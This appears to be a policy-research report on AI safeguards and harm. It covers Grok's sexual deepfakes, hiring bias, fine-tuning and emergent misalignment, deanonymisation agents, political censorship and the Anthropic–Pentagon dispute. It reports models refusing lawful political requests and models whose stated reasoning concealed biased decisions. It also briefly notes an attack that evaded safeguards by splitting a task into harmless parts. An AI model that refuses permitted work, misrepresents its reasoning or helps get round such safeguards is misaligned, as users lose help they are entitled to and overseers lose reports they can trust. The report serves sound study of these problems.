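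Still, the confirmed conversations suggest why some abuse continued. Only 5.2% of them involved replacing someone's clothes with swimwear, the kind of edit the January announcement had singled out. Many contained a series of requests for small changes to clothing or pose, each of which could look innocent without the photograph. A filter that checks single phrases will miss these requests, and Fontana and colleagues recommend judging the whole conversation, including the images, before anything is made public.

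Better control of accounts might also have helped. Of the 839 people who made the confirmed requests, 170 did so more than once and accounted for 56% of the cases. The nine most active people accounted for a fifth of the cases, or about 310 conversations. Suspending their accounts early would have prevented many images without any change to the model, unless they had opened new accounts.

Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026) reports that *Wired* found xAI's own website still hosting dozens of sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American politician in June. In October, The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) cited Reuters findings that Grok still produced sexualised images when users said the subjects had not consented, but it did not give the date of Reuters' tests.

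### What regulators have found

In June 2026, Canada's privacy commissioner found that X and xAI had broken federal privacy law, and that the tool had launched without sufficient protections or an adequate assessment (Junet, 2026, *Grok, X et xAI épinglés au Canada pour des deepfakes sexualisés*). The investigation had begun in January (Karadeglija, 2026, *Privacy commissioner says Grok deepfakes violated Canadian privacy law*). The finding is the most direct official support for the view that insufficient testing contributed to the harm.

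Other inquiries have taken longer:

- Ireland's Data Protection Commission (2026) opened an inquiry in February into how X had handled the personal data of Europeans, including children.
- Britain's data protection regulator, ICO (2026), had reached no view when it announced its own investigation that month.
- The British media regulator's case page, Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), listed the case as open in October, with no finding on whether X had broken the law. Digital Policy Alert (2026) records an earlier decision by Ofcom that xAI itself was outside its jurisdiction.
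- The European Commission's investigation was also unresolved in early December.

Vergnolle (2026) notes in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* that European law requires very large platforms to assess the risks of their services, yet X had published three annual reports without mentioning Grok. One report classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". Vergnolle also cites internal documents which suggest that Grok's safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025.

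Whether Grok's safeguards were weak by choice is in dispute. In November 2026, Oregon and Virginia sued SpaceX, which now owns xAI. *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports the states' claim that the company deliberately gave Grok weaker safeguards to attract users. No court has ruled on this. *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images* (Fatimah, 2026) quotes an earlier post from Grok's account that referred to "lapses in safeguards", but a chatbot's post is weak evidence of what its makers knew or intended.

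### Would the abuse have happened anyway?

The 14-fold increase doesn't measure the effect of weak safeguards, because X had introduced the editing feature only two days before Musk's posts, which then advertised it to a huge audience. The fall after 8 January is equally hard to interpret, because charging for a feature reduces harmless use as well as abuse, and the novelty may have been wearing off.

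For a single image, though, cause and effect are clear, because that image would not have appeared in the thread if Grok had refused the request. It is unclear how many users would have turned to another tool.

Some people would have made sexual deepfakes with other software even if general-purpose AI had stronger safeguards. A 2026 study by Cuevas and Ribeiro, cited by Fontana and colleagues, found that a new American rule did not suppress activity on three forums where people make them. People on such forums already know where to find the software.

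But most people who made confirmed requests on X appeared only once in the data. Someone who makes a single request is probably less likely to seek out special software than someone who makes dozens. The number of images also suggests that many offenders were new. Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums of its kind, hosted 43,000 sexual videos at its peak in 2023, while Grok posted well over a million sexualised images in nine days. Videos take more work than pictures, so the figures are not equivalent, but it seems unlikely that most of Grok's users would otherwise have made and published the same images.

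The claim that weaker safeguards lead to more harm therefore has strong support for this kind of misuse. It should be strongest for products that are easy to use, reach many people and produce output that is harmful in itself. It is weaker where the output is only a small part of what an offender needs, or where an equally convenient tool is available.

### The same model before and after post-training

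For discrimination, the most useful comparison so far is by Wang, Shen and Thaler, who gave hiring decisions to ten models before and after post-training. The gaps by race, gender and disability were all smaller before post-training, whereas they should have been larger if less post-training meant more discrimination.

The earlier versions barely responded to qualifications, so this does not mean an employer should use them. Suppose two groups each have 100 qualified and 100 unqualified applicants, and a model without post-training advances 50 of the qualified and 50 of the unqualified applicants in each group to interview. After post-training, it advances 82 of the qualified applicants in one group and 78 in the other, along with 20 of the unqualified applicants in each. The gap among qualified applicants has grown from zero to four percentage points, yet 28 more qualified people in the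 less favoured group get an interview. A paired audit would find that the model had become more biased, but almost any qualified applicant would prefer to be assessed by the later version.

The comparison also cannot isolate the effect of a safeguard. Post-training teaches a model to follow instructions and weigh evidence as well as to avoid prejudice, and a model that ignores most of a résumé may also ignore signs of group membership. To measure the effect of the fairness training, someone would have to train a second version of the model without it and change nothing else. Developers could do this, but outsiders usually lack the training examples and the money.

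Training against one form of bias can leave another in place, as it seems to have done with GPT-3.5's covert prejudice against African American English. The safeguard did some good, since open insults are harmful in themselves, but it also made the remaining prejudice harder to find.

### Do safeguards survive fine-tuning?

A developer's safeguards may not last once another company trains the model further. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) showed that training on ordinary, harmless examples could make models comply with more harmful requests. A vendor could therefore weaken a safeguard by accident while adapting a model to its own business.

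Later work found that the damage can spread well beyond the subject of the new training. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4o further on a narrow set of flawed programming answers. The altered model gave hostile or dangerous answers about 20% of the time to selected questions unrelated to programming, while the original gave none. The altered model still refused most openly harmful requests, so a vendor that checked only for refusals could have missed the change. Because the questions were chosen to reveal the problem, the 20% figure does not estimate how often such a model would misbehave in everyday use.

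Safeguards that developers build in earlier may be more durable. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) filtered text about biological threats out of a model's pre-training data. The model was much harder to retrain for dangerous biology than models whose developers had added protections afterwards, though it could still use such information if someone supplied it in a prompt. Prejudice is harder to filter out than technical knowledge because it is not confined to a few documents, and crude filters have already removed much of Black Americans' writing from training collections.

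Fine-tuning matters most for open-weight models, because the developer cannot see or undo what others do to their copies. Fontana and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which Hawkins, Mittelstadt and Russell found that public hosting sites carried many models for making sexual images of people without their consent. This shows that altered models are easy to get, but measuring how much abuse they add would require knowing how people use them and what they would have used instead.

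None of these experiments measured discrimination in hiring or lending. The closest evidence comes from Kondapally and colleagues, who tried to train dialect bias out of a Llama model and got mixed results. A vendor that fine-tunes a model should therefore repeat the developer's bias tests, since the model may now be more or less biased than the original results showed.

### Why strength is a poor measure for bias

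With sexual images, a stronger safeguard blocks more abuse, and the main drawback is that it may block some legitimate pictures. With discrimination, a stronger safeguard can also increase unequal treatment. Training that removes a preference for white applicants can overshoot and create one for Black applicants, as it may have done in several newer models. A block list that filters out slurs can also filter out the dialect of the people they target, and a cautious chatbot can refuse to help a tenant report racist abuse. Weakening any of these safeguards, however, could bring back the problem it was meant to prevent.

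Harm depends less on how strong a safeguard is than on what it targets and how well the developer has tested it. Suppose a hiring model puts applicants at a disadvantage of 3 percentage points if their name suggests they belong to a particular racial group, and another 3 if they write in a dialect associated with that group. A safeguard that removes the whole effect of names halves the disadvantage for applicants with both the name and the dialect, but does nothing for those with only the dialect. If the developer then reports that the model is free of racial bias, an employer may stop checking for the bias that remains.

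The evidence therefore suggests that developers can reduce particular biases when they know what to look for. Newer models no longer favor white-sounding names as older ones did, which may be an example. But weaker safeguards do not reliably lead to more discrimination. A developer that cut back its fairness training might produce a model that discriminated more, less or against different people, and the only way to find out would be to test that model in its intended use.

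### From individual abuse to aggregate harm

Some aggregate harm consists of many individual abuses, so safeguards that prevent those abuses can also reduce the aggregate harm. The Grok case shows how such harm can become structural even when a filter applies the same rules to everyone. Fontana and colleagues found that 81% of the people targeted in the confirmed conversations appeared to be women. About 23% were private individuals, although this figure is uncertain because the AI model that sorted targets by public role was right only about half the time. A filter that let through the same share of requests about men and women would still expose far more women to abuse, because users request more images of women.

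Such abuse could also affect women who never appear in an image, if they stop posting photographs or leave public debate to avoid becoming targets. That would be a loss of free expression as well as privacy. The study counted images and did not follow victims or other users after publication, so it cannot show how many people kept quiet. Researchers could check whether women's posting on X changed in January 2026 relative to similar platforms, but they would need data that X controls.

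Stricter filters would not help with some other aggregate harms, because these arise from requests that a model has no reason to refuse. When many employers use the same screening model, each request to score a résumé is legitimate, and the harm lies in the pattern of rejections. When readers rely on one chatbot for news, each answer may be accurate while some publishers lose their audience.

Safeguards could even add to structural harm. If one model serves most of a market, a mistaken refusal affects most of its users, and they have few alternatives. An overly cautious safeguard on immigration, for instance, could make the same information harder for millions of people to find. No experiment has yet compared societies or markets with stronger and weaker safeguards while holding model use constant. The effect of safeguards on such harms is largely unknown, and limits on how many institutions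 depend on one model may matter more.

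## Who is able to prevent the harm?

Duties on developers should be the main protection against bias only if developers can prevent more of it than vendors, employers or governments can. A large panel of specialists assigned most of the responsibility to developers and governments. Experiments with hiring models show that vendors can remove some bias themselves, but many lack the access required for the most reliable method.

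### The 2025 Delphi study

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts from 37 countries about the 24 risks in the MIT repository. They used the Delphi method, asking the same questions in three rounds from September to November 2025. Before the second and third rounds, the experts saw charts of everyone's ratings and read each other's anonymous written reasons, and they could change their answers. About four-fifths completed all three rounds.

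The experts rated only the risks they said they knew about. One hundred claimed expertise in unfair discrimination, 89 in unequal performance across groups and 106 in loss of privacy. For each risk, they scored seven kinds of actor from 1 to 5, separately for vulnerability and responsibility. The actors included developers, deployers, users and "governance actors" (governments, regulators and standards bodies). They also included infrastructure providers, which supply computing power, cloud services or data, and "affected stakeholders", such as job applicants assessed by AI they may never use themselves.

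The responsibility score combined three things:

- **Obligation:** how far the actor should take the lead in dealing with the risk.
- **Capability:** how far it has the skills and resources to do so.
- **Causal influence:** how far it causes the harm or contributes to it.

Developers of general-purpose models received median responsibility scores of 4 or 5 for nearly every risk, as did governance actors for most risks. Affected people usually scored 2 or 3 for responsibility, but they and users scored 4 or 5 for vulnerability on nearly every risk. One expert wrote that affected people lack the "agency and systemic leverage" to reduce the risks, so holding them responsible could make the harm worse.

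MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a summary of the study, compares this pattern to aviation and medicine, where passengers and patients suffer most from failures that engineers, manufacturers and regulators are responsible for preventing. Binding standards, enforcement and liability give those industries a reason to protect the public, and the summary describes the equivalents for AI as weak or missing. This supports imposing legal duties on developers, but those duties depend on governments that are willing to enforce them.

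### How much did the experts expect mitigation to help?

The experts also estimated how much harm each risk would cause by 2030 in two scenarios. In one, organisations and governments carried on as they were. In the other, they made "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to reduce the risks. The average severity of each risk, on a five-point scale, was between 0.36 and 0.53 points lower in the second scenario. The estimated chance of catastrophe was also lower, as these examples show.

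| Risk | Chance of catastrophe with no new measures | With pragmatic measures |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18% | 11% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |

Even with these measures, the experts gave every risk at least a 5% chance of catastrophe. Discrimination and loss of privacy were not among the five risks that stayed above 10%, so the experts' estimate for each was between 5% and 10%.

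Those figures are hard to interpret because "catastrophic" covered very different outcomes. For unequal treatment, it meant systemic oppression on a global scale, and for privacy it meant a total surveillance state or a worldwide loss of privacy. But financial losses above $100 billion also counted. One expert doubted that pragmatic measures could keep the cost of discrimination below $20 billion a year. At that rate, losses would reach the financial threshold in five years, even without systemic oppression on a global scale.

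Another expert estimated that, with no new measures, discrimination had a 70% chance of causing "substantial" harm and a 30% chance of causing "severe" harm, the level just below catastrophic. The expert thought that bias audits, more varied training data, human oversight and basic compliance with the law would reduce the chance of severe harm to 20%, but that competition would lead some companies to apply such measures unevenly or avoid them.

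Neither scenario specified who would do what. Saeri and colleagues deliberately kept the description short, and acknowledge that the experts may have imagined different policies. One expert may have pictured stricter duties on developers, and another better checks by employers. The estimates therefore can't show how much of the improvement would come from developers.

### The experts who put others first

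Saeri and colleagues published some of the experts' written comments, several of which disagreed with the majority. One expert wanted users of AI to bear more responsibility for discrimination than developers of general-purpose AI. The expert compared a model to a knife, arguing that if the law blamed manufacturers for stabbings, they would eventually sell only blunt knives, and a determined attacker would pick up a club instead. The expert also argued that nobody can trace a particular act of discrimination to a particular training choice.

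The comparison with a knife fits deliberate misuse better than biased screening. A model can favour some names even when the recruiter doesn't intend it, whereas a knife has no tendency to cut one group more than another. The point about tracing is stronger for individual decisions than for overall patterns. Wang, Shen and Thaler could not have explained why a model rejected a particular applicant, but they tested models before and after post-training and found the stage at which the gaps between groups grew.

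Another expert stressed the role of infrastructure providers. Cloud companies choose which models to offer, which bias checks to sell with them and what those checks cost. The expert said many developers of specialised products switch on the bias detection in Microsoft's Azure cloud service and trust it to work. Developers can also use extra computing power to review each answer a second time, but that makes their product more expensive than its rivals. A cloud company could therefore reduce discrimination by making the checks cheap, without changing any model.

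One expert with experience on the deployer's side ranked deployers as most able to prevent privacy harms. A deployer decides what data to collect, what to remove before it reaches the model, how long to keep records and who can see them. It also chooses the supplier and can insist on a contract that bars the supplier from storing the data or training on it. The developer usually knows none of this. For example, if a clinic keeps every patient's conversation with a chatbot for ten years and a hacker steals them, the clinic's decisions contributed more to the harm than the model did.

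Who is best placed to prevent a loss of privacy depends on where the personal data came from, which a single score for "loss of privacy" does not show. For example, if a model memorised a patient's address during training, a clinic using the model can neither see the training data nor delete the address from the model.

### What expert opinion can establish

The study shows that a broad group of experts still gave developers and governments most of the responsibility after reading each other's objections. But it does not show that developers are the most able to prevent harm, because the experts never scored capability separately. For example, one expert might give a developer 5 for obligation, 2 for capability and 5 for causal influence, while another gives it 4 for all three. If both took a simple average, both would report 4, although the first thinks the developer can do little about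 the problem.

Saeri and colleagues acknowledge this limit, and say that disagreement about responsibility is largely about values and that more data would not settle it. They also did not ask which measures would work or what each would cost.

The choice of experts may also have affected the results. Of the 227 who gave their type of employer, 156 worked at universities or other research organisations and only nine at frontier AI companies. Almost four-fifths of the experts were from Europe or North America. Some volunteered through a public form, and people who volunteer for a study of AI risk may be more worried about it than their colleagues. Few of the people who would have to carry out the duties took part, so the panel may have misjudged how practical those duties are.

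In an earlier survey, from 2024, 76 experts, including specialists in discrimination, judged how well 27 measures would reduce large-scale risks from general-purpose AI. Three measures received more than 60% agreement in all four areas of risk: sharing reports of safety incidents and security information, outside audits of models before release, and risk assessments before release. More than 40% of the experts also included them in their preferred combination of measures.

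All three measures produce information that someone must still act on. An audit can reveal that a model penalises a dialect, but the developer or vendor then has to find a way to remove the penalty. The survey also recorded what experts believed would be effective, and it predates many of the relevant experiments.

### Can vendors and employers reduce a model's bias?

Several hiring experiments suggest that downstream firms can fix some of a model's faults, though not all. This weakens one argument for putting the main duties on developers, which is that downstream firms lack the access to fix such faults.

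Some disparities depend on settings that any vendor can change. Chen and Xiao found an ethnic disparity that disappeared when they let the models declare a tie. Comparing texts side by side, rather than rating them separately, enlarged DeepSeek-V3's average dialect gap by about 52%, so a vendor that switched to separate ratings would cut the gap by about a third (1 − 1 ÷ 1.52 ≈ 0.34). The vendor wouldn't need access to the model's parameters, but it would need to know that the format mattered.

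Telling a model to be fair is even easier, but much less dependable. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025), Karvonen and Marks found that an instruction to avoid discrimination could remove bias in simple hiring tests. They then added details that an employer might include, such as the company's name, a description of its culture and an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Bias reappeared despite the instruction, with gaps of up to 12 percentage points. A vendor that had tested only the simple prompt would have missed it.

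Vendors can use redaction, removing details such as names before the model sees an application, but Karvonen and Marks found that models could still infer a candidate's group from clues such as their college. They also found that the resulting bias did not show in the models' written reasoning. A vendor could remove the college too, but an employer may want that information. Dialect is even harder to redact because it appears in everything the applicant writes.

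The most successful method changed the model's internal calculations. As a model processes a résumé, it represents the text as long lists of numbers called activations. Karvonen and Marks compared the activations for different groups to find a direction that corresponded to race and another that corresponded to gender. They then neutralised those directions each time the model ran. In simplified form, the adjustment is:

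*h*′ = *h* − (*h*·*u* − *m*)*u*

Here *h* is the original list of numbers, *u* is the direction associated with race (scaled to length 1), *h*·*u* is the résumé's position along that direction, and *m* is a neutral value. Suppose résumés with white-sounding names average 3 along this direction and those with Black-sounding names average 1. If *m* is 2, the adjustment moves every résumé to 2. The model can then no longer use that direction to tell the groups apart, while information in other directions, such as the candidate's experience, stays the same.

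This reduced the gaps to below 2.5 percentage points in every setting, and usually to below 1 point, with little loss of performance. The gains held when the prompts included realistic details, even though Karvonen and Marks had found the directions using simple artificial examples. But the hiring decisions were simulated, and the adjustment dealt only with race and gender, so a vendor would need further tests for disability, dialect or age.

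Only someone with access to a model's internal calculations can use this method. A vendor has that access when it runs an open-weight model on its own computers. If it can reach the model only through the developer's servers, the developer would have to make the adjustment or offer it as a setting.

Vendors can also try to train the bias out, but this is less predictable, as Kondapally and colleagues' mixed results with a Llama model showed.

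Downstream firms can therefore reduce a model's bias themselves. They can avoid formats that create or increase it, and with an open-weight model they may be able to remove much of the bias linked to race and gender. But many small vendors lack the staff and test data to do this well, so a single correction by the developer would still reach more products.

### A proposal to divide the duties

Raman, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI*, propose dividing the work according to what each party can find out. They note that what counts as fair depends on the context, and a general-purpose model has no single context when its developer releases it. They therefore specify what companies should investigate and disclose, rather than requiring particular results, such as a selection rate for one group that is at least 80% of another's.

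Their "providers" include developers and any other organisation that makes a general-purpose model available to others, including sites such as Hugging Face that host other people's models. This definition would extend some duties to companies like the cloud providers that one of the Delphi experts was worried about.

| | What it should disclose | What it should evaluate |
|---|---|---|
| Provider | Whom it supplies with the model, and where the model came from | How choices made during development affect fairness later on |
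| Deployer | Information about its users and how it personalises the product | How the product treats different groups where it is in use |

A provider that does not study the effects of its own choices should at least release enough information for outside researchers to do so.

Speech recognition shows why Raman and colleagues want both parties to investigate. Such software makes more mistakes with speakers of African American English, and a provider can measure this in its own tests. If a court uses the software to produce transcripts, the mistakes can enter the official record and affect a judgement. The court is better placed to notice this, since it knows whether anyone checks the transcripts. If many courts use the same software, speakers of the dialect may get less justice overall, and nobody can measure that without knowing which courts use it. This is one reason providers should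 disclose whom they supply.

Under the proposal, providers would do research and make disclosures, but would not have to guarantee fair results. Raman and colleagues argue that scientists still know little about how a developer's choices affect fairness in later products, and they question the common belief that curating the training data can ensure it. The evidence on dialect supports their caution, since nobody has yet shown how much correcting the filters and reward models would reduce bias. A law that required a particular curation method could be expensive and do little to make products fairer.

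Publishing information can itself change behaviour. Raman and colleagues cite audits that found racial disparities in predictive policing systems. The audits led to public outcry, and authorities then suspended or substantially changed some of the systems. But Raman and colleagues accept that disclosure does not guarantee accountability, and that it can do harm if it exposes sensitive information. They also want to limit the burden on smaller companies.

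Their proposal is weakest when a company knows about a fault and doesn't fix it. Suppose a developer publishes a test showing that its model scores applicants five points lower when they write in a certain dialect. A vendor that uses the model cannot correct it, but warns employers about the result in its own documentation. Both companies have disclosed what they know, but the applicants still lose five points. Only a duty to correct the fault, or a customer willing to buy a different model, would help them.

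Sharing duties can make protection stronger or weaker. If a developer's tests catch 70% of serious faults and a vendor's tests catch half of the rest, only 15% reach employers. But if each company relies on the other and neither tests, every fault reaches employers. Saeri and colleagues call this an "accountability sink", in which many parties share responsibility and none accepts it. They would keep primary responsibility with developers and governance actors, and treat other parties' checks as additional layers.

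### How discrimination law reached a software vendor

Discrimination law can give a vendor a reason to test its products even if no AI law requires it. The leading American example is *Mobley v. Workday*, a lawsuit that Derek Mobley filed in federal court in California in 2023. Workday sells recruitment software to employers, including tools that screen applicants. Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, said employers using Workday's software had rejected him for more than 100 jobs. He alleged that the screening tools discriminated by race, age and disability. Workday denies this and says its customers control their hiring decisions.

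The central legal question was whether discrimination law applied to Workday, which was not the employer. In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin rejected the argument that Workday was an "employment agency", because Mobley had not alleged that it found workers for employers. But she let the case continue on the theory that Workday was the employers' agent. According to the complaint, employers had handed Workday part of the traditional hiring task of deciding which applicants to reject or advance. Its software allegedly took part in those decisions and did more than mechanically apply the employers' criteria.

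Lin dismissed the claim of intentional discrimination but allowed claims of disparate impact, which do not depend on anyone's intention.

In May 2025, Lin allowed the age claim to proceed as a collective action, which other applicants aged 40 and over could join. Workday had told the court that its tools were involved in 1.1 billion rejections during the relevant period. With that many decisions, even a small bias could show up in the overall pattern.

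These rulings decided which claims could proceed, not whether the software had discriminated. They still gave other vendors a reason to audit their products, keep records and demand better information from the developers whose models they use. An employer that buys its screening from a vendor may still be liable, and the vendor may be sued too.

The same reasoning would be harder to apply to the developer of a general-purpose model. Employers hand a hiring task to a company like Workday, but they may have no contract with the developer whose model a vendor uses, and that developer may not know that its model is used to screen applicants. A developer that sold its own recruitment product would be much closer to Workday's position.

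## Effects on civil liberties, and what developers can do about them

People cannot choose a different police force or immigration service if one treats them unfairly, whereas a job applicant can try another employer. General-purpose AI could particularly affect privacy, freedom of expression and due process. Researchers have measured what models can infer about people and which political requests models refuse, but there is much less public evidence of how governments use these models.

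### Inferring what people did not disclose

Models can work out personal details that a writer never stated. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) gives the example of a post about traffic near "the Industrial Area roundabout", a mall that was crowded before the Muslim sunset prayer, and the price of karak, a spiced tea. The writer also remembers watching the opening of the 2010 Asian Games after school. A reader could conclude from these clues that the writer lives in Doha and is about 28 to 33 years old, and a model can make such inferences for millions of posts.

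AI models can infer personal details even from material that people did not write. *When Ads Become Profiles* (2025) gave models the advertisements that people had seen online. Google's Gemini chose the right age bracket for 41% of users, about twice as often as a simple baseline, and its average error was less than one bracket.

Several such details together can identify someone. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) built an AI agent that tries to name the person behind an anonymous account. A model first summarises the account's posts into a profile of the writer's career, interests and background. The agent then searches the web for people who fit the profile, and either names one or gives no name.

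The researchers tested the agent on 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had publicly linked their accounts to their LinkedIn pages. After the researchers removed the links and other direct identifiers, the agent correctly named 226 users (67%) and wrongly named 25. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4. The agent also appeared to identify 9 of 33 scientists from partly redacted interview transcripts that the AI company Anthropic had published.

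The forum users were probably easier to identify than most people, because they had not tried to hide. But Lermen and colleagues see no reason for the rate of wrong guesses to rise with ordinary accounts. If a government ran the agent on 10,000 accounts, it would spend $10,000 to $40,000 and, at the rates in the test, name about 6,700 people correctly and 740 wrongly. If ordinary accounts were so much harder that the agent named only 1,000 people correctly but still named 740 wrongly, more than two in five of the names would be wrong.

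Models also make it possible to search large collections of messages by meaning. Software turns each message into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for messages with similar meanings. A search for plans to protest could then find "see you in the square at six", which a keyword search would miss. A language model can read the closest matches and pick out the relevant ones. This last step made a large difference when Lermen and colleagues matched forum accounts to LinkedIn pages. With settings that kept 99% of matches correct, embeddings alone found 4.4% of users, and adding a model that reasoned about the closest matches raised this to 45.1%.

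Developers have few good ways to prevent this, because each step looks like ordinary work. Lermen and colleagues describe an earlier attack that got past a model's safeguards by splitting the job into harmless tasks. A developer could look for accounts that profile thousands of people, but it could not monitor people running their own copies of an open-weight model. Users cannot easily protect themselves either. *Beyond PII* (2025) notes that tools for removing names and cities from messages do little when a landmark reveals the city. Researchers have also neglected the problem. *Position* (2025) found that only 5.8% of published work on privacy and language models dealt with indirect inference.

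### Surveillance that deters speech

If governments can identify their critics cheaply, the chilling effect of surveillance could grow. Reports document some government interest in this kind of monitoring. In March 2025, Axios reported that the US State Department was starting AI-assisted reviews of student visa holders' social media accounts to find apparent supporters of Hamas. That October, OpenAI reported that it had banned accounts with apparent links to Chinese government entities. Their users had asked ChatGPT to help with proposals for monitoring social media, and one wanted a plan for tracking the travel of Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority. Those requests show an intention to build surveillance systems, but they don't show that the systems were built.

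The effect on speech is harder to establish. The legal scholar Jonathon Penney found in 2016 that views of Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects fell after the 2013 revelations about American mass surveillance. His study suggests that people change their behaviour when they learn they are being monitored, but it predates today's language models. Widespread self-censorship because of AI is a reasonable fear, but it is still largely unmeasured.

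### Models that avoid or slant political subjects

Governments can also influence what a model will write. Since August 2023, China has required generative AI to uphold "core socialist values". Companies whose services could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register the services before launch. CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* reports that companies had registered 611 services by November 2025.

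In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (2026), Pan and Xu put 145 questions about Chinese politics to nine models released between 2023 and 2025. When the questions were in Chinese, the four Chinese models refused between 10% and 60% of them, while the American models refused at most 2.8%. Some answers were false, such as one Chinese model's description of Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist. The gap in refusals was much smaller for less sensitive topics, so weaker technology cannot fully explain it. Pan and Xu caution that their comparison does not prove that regulation caused the gap.

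In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) later asked models for help with lawful, peaceful political activity, changing only whether the setting was China, a foreign democracy or an invented place. Chinese models were substantially more likely to refuse when the setting was China. Refusals rose by 27.1 percentage points when a request would help people organise, compared with 15.0 points when it opposed the government. Models even refused some requests to organise in support of the government. This resembles earlier findings about Chinese censors, who tolerated much criticism but suppressed posts that could lead to collective action.

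These results are more informative than a direct comparison between countries. Liu and colleagues also estimated that Chinese models singled out political requests for refusal 18.4 points more than American models did, but the difference was not statistically significant and disappeared when they left out two American models. The effect of the Chinese setting also appeared in open-weight models, so a political restriction may spread to products in other countries when vendors download a model.

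American models have a related problem. *'Multi-part case study on China's media'* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes tests by the Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's decisions. From Australia, the board asked ten American and Chinese models for material criticising leaders in ten countries. The models refused 34% of requests about countries with restrictive speech laws and 14% of those about freer countries. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 refused all five requests for a protest flyer about Xi Jinping, but produced all five about Donald Trump. Two models, Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4 Fast, refused none of the political requests, so developers can avoid this behaviour.

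Slant can also enter through training text. Osmonbekov describes a study in *Nature* in which researchers trained a Llama model on 6,400 examples of news scripted by the Chinese state. Nearly 80% of the time, its answers were more favourable to Beijing than the original model's. The researchers also found phrases from state media in the output of several American models, but did not show that Beijing had deliberately targeted those models.

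Developers can repeat the Oversight Board's test by changing only the country in a request. They can also filter state propaganda out of training data, as *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) did with Russian text. The paper argues that Russian law suppresses some opinions, so text from Russian websites overstates support for the official view. Someone has to decide what counts as propaganda, however, and a crude filter could also remove dissidents' writing. Democratic governments can put pressure on developers too, as the American order on "woke AI" did through purchasing rules.

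### Decisions that people cannot examine

Due process is the right to a fair procedure when the state takes away someone's liberty, benefits or legal status. To challenge a decision, people need to know the reasons and evidence behind it, and to reach someone with the power to change it. A language model's explanation of a decision can omit the real reasons. In the hiring experiments by Karvonen and Marks, for instance, the models' written reasoning did not mention the bias that affected their decisions.

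Police use general-purpose AI to draft reports. Draft One, a product from the police technology company Axon, uses an OpenAI model to turn body-camera audio into a draft report, which an officer then edits. In July 2025, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, reported that the product did not keep the original draft. Without that draft, a defendant could not find out whether the officer or the software had made a mistake in the report. California has since passed a law requiring police to disclose the use of AI in reports and keep the first draft. Axon and the police could fix this problem by keeping the first draft, without changing the model.

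American courts have sometimes accepted software that defendants cannot inspect. In 2016, Eric Loomis challenged his prison sentence because the judge had considered a score from COMPAS, a risk-assessment tool whose method was a trade secret. Wisconsin's Supreme Court upheld the sentence. It allowed judges to consider such scores if they were warned about the tool's limits and did not treat the scores as decisive.

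The best-known welfare failures, including the Dutch scandal, involved older, specialised systems. Similar failures with general-purpose models are plausible but less well documented. In immigration, for example, an agent like the one Lermen and colleagues built could attribute a stranger's posts to a visa holder. The visa holder could correct the mistake only if officials disclosed the posts and explained how they had found them.

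Developers can help by keeping old versions of their models available, so that an expert can rerun a disputed case. But only the agency can tell people that it used AI and give them a chance to appeal.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

A 2026 dispute tested whether a developer can limit what a government does with its model. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the undisputed facts. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. The terms for military users allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

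In autumn 2025, the Pentagon told Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. The company agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for the first, and that AI made surveillance possible in ways that existing law did not address. The Pentagon objected to a supplier setting the limits. It has said that it does not intend to use Claude for either purpose, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*.

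On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree, and the company refused. President Trump then ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. In March, Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk" under two laws that let the government exclude risky technology. Challenges under one of these laws go straight to the federal appeals court in Washington, so Anthropic sued there as well as in California, and the two courts reached opposite results.

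| | California district court, 27 August | Washington appeals court, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Who can pose a supply chain risk under the law | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Why the government acted | To punish Anthropic for criticising it | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
| Whether Anthropic had a fair chance to respond | No, the government should have heard it first | Yes, a hearing afterwards was enough |
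| Result | Set aside one designation | Upheld the other, by two votes to one |

In California, Judge Rita Lin doubted that the government saw Anthropic as a threat. A day after the formal designation, a senior Pentagon official had written to Amodei about a new contract: "I think we are very close here." Lin accepted that the Pentagon could choose another supplier, but held that it could not impose sweeping penalties on a company for its views.

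The majority in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) saw a real operational risk because Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude and had questioned Claude's use in a military operation. Under the broader law, a supplier's good intentions made no difference. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that the majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law. The courts' differing views of why the government acted are harder to reconcile.

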